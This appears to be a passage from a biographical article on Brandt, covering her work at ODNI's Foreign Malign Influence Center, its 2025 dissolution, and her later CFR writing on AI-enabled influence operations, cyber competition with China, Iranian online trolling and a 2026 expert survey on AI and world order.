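Brandt's official biography credits the center with building a process that applied the intelligence agencies' media forensics to AI-made influence campaigns. Haines (2024) described the process to the Senate Intelligence Committee that May in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*. Election analysts who came across a suspicious recording could quickly consult a group of forensic experts from across the agencies. The experts used Semantic Forensics, a set of detection tools from DARPA, the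 Pentagon's research agency, along with commercial software and publicly available information. State and local officials could ask for help through the FBI with a recording they suspected was fake if it broke a law or had a link to a foreign actor.

In the late October update, the agencies reported that Russian actors had spread a false claim that Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, had broken the law earlier in his career. The agencies examined the media involved and found several signs of manipulation that matched Russian methods, so the evidence that exposed the fake also helped identify who made it.

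The software looks for traces of AI, so it can't catch a fake like the hit-and-run video, in which an actress told a false story to an ordinary camera. When senators asked Haines if her office would declare a fake that appeared late in the campaign to be false, she said she did not want to be the arbiter of fact and fiction for voters.

### Results and criticism

The public updates are the clearest achievement of Brandt's time at the center. Kirkpatrick wanted more detail, but called regular press briefings a great step forward and "really quite radical" for intelligence agencies. Brandt's biography says the center shared more information with Americans than in any earlier election and earned praise "from both sides of the aisle". The first claim is plausible, but the biography doesn't name anyone who praised the center. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee,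 applauded the briefings (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2024), but his statement is evidence of praise from only one party.

The updates were often too general to help voters much. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) warned that Russia was building networks of "U.S. and other Western personalities" but named none of them. In September the Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT over some $10 million sent to Tenet Media, a company that published conservative influencers. Millions of people had seen its videos by then, and none of them could have recognised the influencers from the July warning. Naming the company in July might have ruined a criminal case, so ODNI may have had little choice.

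ABC News' *Russia is relying on unwitting Americans to spread election disinformation* reported that by July officials had issued twice as many private notifications in the 2024 election cycle as in an earlier one, but would not give the number. The increase is a poor measure of how well the center performed. In ABC News' *Presidential election a prime target for foreign disinformation, intelligence officials say*, an official offered several explanations for it, including the greater appeal of a presidential election, a growing threat and better detection.

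Nobody knows whether any of the warnings changed what people believed. An ODNI official admitted at the June briefing that it was "impossible to measure" whether an influence operation had succeeded, so nobody can say how much a warning reduced its effect. In November 2024, the Congressional Research Service asked whether any measures of the notifications' effectiveness existed. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that partisan noise was drowning the warnings out, according to Penn Today's *The U.S. spies who sound the alarm about election interference*. Kirkpatrick heard the same partisanship in Congress, where Democrats talked only about Russia and Republicans only about Iran.

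Warnings can also do harm if they make foreign governments look more powerful than they are. Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab told Bennett and Sagalyn (2024) on PBS that the "specter" of foreign influence is sometimes much greater than its impact. ODNI's repeated assurances that the vote count was safe were probably the best answer to this.

Civil liberties were a concern from the start. Congress required the center's annual report to address the privacy and rights of Americans whom foreign campaigns might target. The center had no authority over domestic groups, and its notification rules barred any intent to censor or chill political speech. But Russia deliberately worked through real Americans, so a warning about a Russian operation could easily discredit people who were only stating their opinions. Brandt responded that the government should reveal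 "the hidden hand" of a foreign adversary and let citizens decide for themselves. This approach is sound if the government attributes the operation correctly, but outsiders usually could not check whether it had.

Brandt pointed to a different shortcoming, which was that the procedures she inherited and developed were for elections, while foreign governments also target universities and companies. She said the government was still working out how to respond in those areas when she left, although the center's legal remit had always covered them.

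### Dissolution and the 2026 midterms

Brandt left the center in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to office. Her biographies give no month or reason. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's DNI, announced a reorganisation. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* described it as dissolving the center. ODNI called it "refocusing", perhaps because the law did not provide for closing the center until the end of 2028.

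ODNI's fact sheet on the reorganisation gave three reasons:

- The center was redundant, because the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, two other parts of ODNI, already monitored foreign influence.
- The previous administration had used the center and its predecessors to justify suppressing free speech.
- The center had a relationship of several years with social media companies that "may have been used" against Americans.

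The change would save at least $7 million a year, about 1 percent of the savings that ODNI expected from the whole reorganisation.

The redundancy argument is the most reasonable of these, since a dozen people coordinating the work of much larger offices are an obvious place to cut costs. Emerson Brooking, also of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, rejected it. In Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*, he said the center was "supposed to solve for redundancy" because its job was to sort through the agencies' assessments and notify decision-makers. He thought Gabbard was ending the center "in all but name".

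The evidence for censorship is weaker. ODNI offered no example from Brandt's time as director. Its one example was that the election threats executive had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020, when Trump was president and Brandt was at ASD. The center opened two years later. The example could still justify concern about contacts between intelligence officials and social media companies. Brandt did not avoid such contacts, and her Council on Foreign Relations profile lists "revitalized engagement with the technology sector" among her achievements.

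Defense One (2026) reported that many of the center's duties went to the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. For months it was unclear who, if anyone, was the election threats executive. In May 2026 The Record reported that Dave Mastro of the council and James Cangialosi, deputy head of the counterintelligence center, would share the role. They told congressional staff that ODNI would follow the existing notification procedure, so this part of Brandt's work, which began under Trump, outlasted the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

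Warner asked how a warning would now reach local election officials. CISA had lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce, and was giving less help with election security. Shortly before the November midterms, CNN reported, based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, that the channels for passing on such warnings were at their weakest since 2016 (quoted in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026).

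Congress was better informed than the states. By October Jay Clayton had taken over as intelligence chief, and Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said their access had improved under him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). They told journalists that a new classified assessment had found that Russia was again trying to damage the Democrats and that China was running more targeted efforts, but that no country was trying to tamper with votes (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). In 2024 ODNI had published such findings itself. Republicans could easily dismiss the news that Russia was working against Democrats when it came from two Democrats.

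## Writing on AI and influence operations at the Council on Foreign Relations since 2025

Brandt returned to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) as senior fellow for technology and national security. CFR announced the appointment on May 20, 2025, three months before ODNI moved to dissolve her former center, and said her work would cover the national security implications of AI and the governance of emerging technologies. She also teaches at Johns Hopkins. Since her return, she has published mostly short articles, along with one larger project, a 2026 survey of experts.

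### What AI changes in influence operations

In a November 2025 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Brandt said influence operations are becoming harder to attribute because more governments and non-state groups run them, commercial firms now sell them as a service, and generative AI and data analysis help those firms do the work. She sees this as the central problem because intelligence officials rely on attribution to distinguish foreign operations, which they should counter, from Americans' constitutionally protected speech.

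Brandt thought public debate focused too much on deepfakes. She was at least as worried that China, whose propaganda had often been clumsy, would learn to do it well. Software can already track opinion across large amounts of text, down to small groups and individuals. A government that combined such software with AI-generated text could publish many versions of a message, see which did best and try again, much as a news site tests two headlines. Brandt had raised this possibility in her 2023 statement to the Senate forum, and by 2025 she had an example of it.

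The example was GoLaxy, a Chinese firm whose internal documents reached researchers at Vanderbilt University (the podcast transcript spells it "Galaxy"). Brandt said the firm had collected data to build profiles of prominent Americans, including, as she remembered it, more than a hundred members of Congress. She said it was also using AI to write more personal and persuasive content. In the documents, the firm also acknowledged working for the Chinese government. Brandt was more careful in a May 2026 essay, writing that the documents suggest Beijing "may already be considering experimenting" with tools to monitor American debates.

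The cautious version is better, since a firm's internal papers show what it built or hoped to sell but little about how well it worked. The headline comparison is also imperfect, because a news site can count the clicks it is after, while a propagandist who wants to change minds can usually count only views and likes. Repeated testing would teach China what attracts attention, which may not be what persuades. The Vanderbilt team has since turned to another concern, warning in The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) that "the world will download" China's largest influence operation, so China would not have to run it.

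### Attack and defence in cyberspace

Brandt told the podcast's host, James Lindsay, that AI was "supercharging offense and defense". Attackers can use it to find weaknesses faster, write code that exploits them and draft convincing phishing emails in many languages. Defenders can use it to notice unusual activity and find weaknesses first. She did not think AI changed the basic imbalance that an attacker has to succeed only once and a defender every time. But defence costs more than attack, so she thought it at least plausible that AI would help defenders more by lowering costs for everyone.

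Two months later, in January 2026, Brandt's CFR colleagues McGuire, Duffy and others cited a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic had disclosed the attack in November. AI agents had carried out 80 to 90 percent of it on their own, at speeds no human hacker could match. This looks like a bigger change than the one Brandt had described, in which AI mainly helped governments do what they already did faster and more cheaply.

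Another contributor, Vinh Nguyen, wrote that more than 80 percent of critical infrastructure companies in the United States, Britain and Germany had deployed AI-generated code, although 70 percent rated its security risk as moderate or high. AI can therefore give defenders more to protect as well as cut the cost of protecting it. Neither finding refutes Brandt's argument, which concerns the eventual balance of costs. But the savings only help companies that use the tools, and in the United States a great many private owners of pipelines, power grids and telephone networks would have to adopt them. Brandt noted that Chinese hackers had gone undetected in some of these networks for years, partly because US intelligence agencies do not monitor the networks, and she did not want the agencies to start.

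### Competition with China

Brandt's own part of the January collection asked who will "win" the AI race and rejected the question. She saw several contests with different rules and discussed three:

- At the frontier, would the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China help Chinese firms catch up?
- In national security, could the Pentagon spend its new AI money quickly and well, having just demoted its main AI office?
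- In international standards, would Washington pay for the diplomacy that its own AI plan called for, and would allies cooperate while it criticised their rules?

She answered none of these, so the piece can hardly be checked as a forecast. Chris McGuire, in the same collection, took more of a risk by predicting that by the end of the year, if current trends held, AI systems would handle projects that take a person a week. Brandt suggested thinking of a decathlon instead of a sprint. The comparison makes clear that a lead in one event does not settle the others, though a decathlon also has a winner.

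In April the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, a model that anyone can download and modify. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, McGuire judged that V4 could not compete with the best American models. Brandt, who wrote the last of the article's three parts, agreed, calling it an incremental advance and putting the American lead at about seven months.

She was concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's. The day before the release, the White House had accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale. Brandt wanted the government to consider financial sanctions on the firms responsible and to put them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would restrict trade with them and make cloud providers and chip vendors wary. She also wanted the government to persuade other countries to treat distillation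 as industrial espionage.

These measures would at least penalize conduct that now has almost no consequences. However, Brandt stated as fact that V4 drew partly on illicitly obtained American technology, citing accusations from the White House and three American companies that compete with DeepSeek. Sanctions would need firmer evidence. Her proposals also do little about the problem Michael Horowitz raised in the same article, that a second-best model can spread very widely if it is cheap and open. Brandt herself had written in January that a lead in innovation was not enough.

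### Iran's trolling

During the 2026 war with Iran, Donald Trump demanded in an expletive-laden post that Tehran open the Strait of Hormuz. The Iranian embassy in Zimbabwe replied, "We've lost the keys," and the embassy in South Africa added that the key was under the flowerpot. The first reply got 6.9 million views, according to *Iran’s diplomats launch a meme war* by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Pro-Iranian influencers also made popular AI-generated videos in the style of Lego films, showing Trump sweating, weeping and losing the war.

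Brandt wrote about this in a *New York Times* guest essay on May 25, which DT Next appears to have reprinted as *Strategic defiance Iran is trolling but US response is muted*, and at more length in *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back*, written for CFR on June 10. The CFR article argues that the usual defences fail because they assume that someone is hiding or lying. Exposure and sanctions work against covert networks, and labels and watermarks work against fakes, but an embassy that jokes under its own name is not hiding, and nobody mistakes a Lego figure for the president. Rebuttal does not help either, because "you can't fact-check a joke".

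This is the most original of her recent arguments, and it shows how far the problem had moved from the one her center was built to address. The notification process existed to reveal hidden foreign involvement, but in this case the involvement was already in the open. The statute's definition of foreign malign influence covers open efforts, so the gap was more in the available responses than in the law.

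Brandt reported that official Iranian accounts on X received about 900 million views, 22 million likes and 76 million shares in the first 50 days of the war. In the June article, she describes this as more than thirty times the engagement of the previous 50 days, but in the essay she applies that multiple only to likes. She writes there that shares rose from 4.3 million to 76 million, a roughly eighteenfold increase. Either increase is very large, though a war would have brought these accounts attention whatever they posted. Brandt acknowledged that reach is not the same as persuasion.

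Her advice changed between the two pieces. In May she wanted American public messaging that was clever, shareable and fluent in its audience's culture. In June she pointed out that trolling favours underdogs, which the United States cannot claim to be, and that Washington could look rattled by plastic toys. She then set four tasks: understand the threat as it develops, with help from regular public reports by AI companies; disrupt Iran's covert networks; publicise its government's repression; and rebuild America's overseas broadcasters and soft power. The last three largely restated the information strategy she had put to the Senate in 2023. None of the four was to answer in kind, and she again opposed covert American influence campaigns. The June article explains convincingly why a rebuttal loses to a joke, but not why sober facts about repression would do better with the same viewers.

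### Fake institutes and fake journalists

The best support for the call for reports from AI companies came in the autumn. In late August OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts in Israel. Brandt explained in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* on September 3 that the institute's website had research papers, many apparently copied, and an index of national sovereignty that praised Russia. The site also listed at least three current or former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts, mostly in English, and told it to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. The institute disputed the reporting in an unsigned statement but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner.

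Few people saw most of the posts. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of level three on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Brandt thought the institution behind the posts mattered more than their reach. Meta said the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic sites. Brandt concluded that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations, almost the same judgement the intelligence agencies had published in September 2024.

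On October 8, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations with much more reach. According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the company rated them 4 and 5 out of 6 and had never before reported an operation it considered high-impact. The Russian operation ran a fake think tank with real employees. The Iranian one used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of nonexistent journalists (CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026)).

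NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. This supports Brandt's emphasis in September on borrowed credibility. It is weaker evidence for the importance of AI, because the Russian operators appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. A social media company would never have seen those reports, which shows why Brandt wants AI companies to publish what they find. But an operator can also download an open model such as DeepSeek V4 and run it privately, where no AI company can watch, and her articles on Iran and the Burke Institute do not address this.

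According to CFR, NBC News and CNN featured her in their October 8 coverage of the two operations, and WBUR featured her in an October 29 program about foreign meddling in the midterms.

Her next article, CFR's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, appeared on November 2, the day before the election. A Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, had falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. The article argues that a chatbot can give a falsehood more credibility than any social media post could. It extends her 2022 work on Chinese state media in search results, which also raised the concern that people trust the service that delivers the answer.

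It is still uncertain whether any of this changes votes or opinions. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### The 2026 expert survey

Brandt's largest project at CFR is a survey on AI and world order in 2035, which she led with Adam Segal, who directs the Council's program on digital policy. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the survey. Between April 30 and June 16, 2026, the team collected 362 responses, 237 of them complete.

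CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, used sliders from 0 to 100 for its two main questions. On the frontier AI slider, one end was two or three actors able to build the most advanced systems, and the other was dozens. On the governance slider, one end was enforced common rules that all major countries follow, and the other was a competing framework in each major country.

The respondents largely agreed on governance. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a mean coherence score of 32 and a median of 29, with more than 80 percent of answers below 50. (The questionnaire put full coherence at 0, so the published scores evidently reverse the scale.) Respondents split on frontier AI, with 46 percent expecting it to stay concentrated and 54 percent expecting it to spread. Most took a clear side, and only 10 percent chose a score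 between 40 and 60.

The survey also asked how seven events would shift these estimates if they happened within three years. A dash means the written results give no figure.

| Event | Effect on frontier AI | Effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | Over 60%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent |
| Binding international treaty | 43%: more concentrated | Over 70%: more coherent |
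| US-China conflict | 53%: more concentrated | 53%: more fragmented |
| State takeover of a leading AI lab | Over 60%: more concentrated | – |
| Open release of a frontier-level model | Over 65%: more widely spread | – |
| Shared computing coalition in the Global South | Over 65%: more widely spread | – |
| Large protests against AI | 54%: minimal effect | 44%: more coherent; 35%: minimal effect |

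The treaty affects governance almost by definition. The answers on accidents are more informative, because only 9 percent thought an accident would make little difference to governance.

CFR recruited respondents by email from its individual and corporate members and from the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes. About 84 percent were based in North America. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older. Almost three-quarters said they were familiar or very familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent said the same of technical developments in AI. Brandt and Segal describe the results as expert expectations and do not claim that the sample is representative. The survey is a poor forecast but useful evidence of what people around American foreign policy expect.

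The overall majority for diffusion came from respondents aged 65 and over, only 32 percent of whom expected frontier AI to stay concentrated. About 57 percent of those aged 35 to 64 expected concentration (61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64), so a younger sample would probably have reversed the result.

In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal drew conclusions that went beyond the survey answers. They wrote that more than 70 percent considered a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change", but the questionnaire asked what effect an accident would have, not which trigger was most likely. About as many people expected the same effect from a treaty. Brandt and Segal's prediction that things will get worse before they improve also did not come from the survey. They think the split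 over frontier AI reflects disagreement about whether ever larger models will keep bringing progress, which is a reasonable guess, but the survey did not ask about it.

### Accidents, loss of control and regulation

The survey is also the closest Brandt's work at CFR comes to AI safety in the broader sense. Respondents thought that AI in military systems made war between great powers more likely, through loss of control over autonomous weapons, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. Only 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep pace with the technology. Brandt and Segal themselves wrote that the leading AI labs remain unaccountable to governments and the public, but they did not propose a law or an agency to change that.

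Brandt is mostly concerned with what hostile governments do with AI. On the podcast she mentioned biological threats among the serious risks but did not elaborate. In her articles from January to September 2026, she did not estimate the likelihood of a catastrophic accident or of an AI system escaping human control, and she took no position on mandatory safety testing. She recommended that AI companies adopt threat reporting but did not ask Congress to require it. On influence operations, she told Lindsay that the country needed a strategy more than new legislation. She has discussed AI regulation more generally with the press, including *The Hill*, which featured her in a September 2026 story about Trump's dismissal of calls for it.
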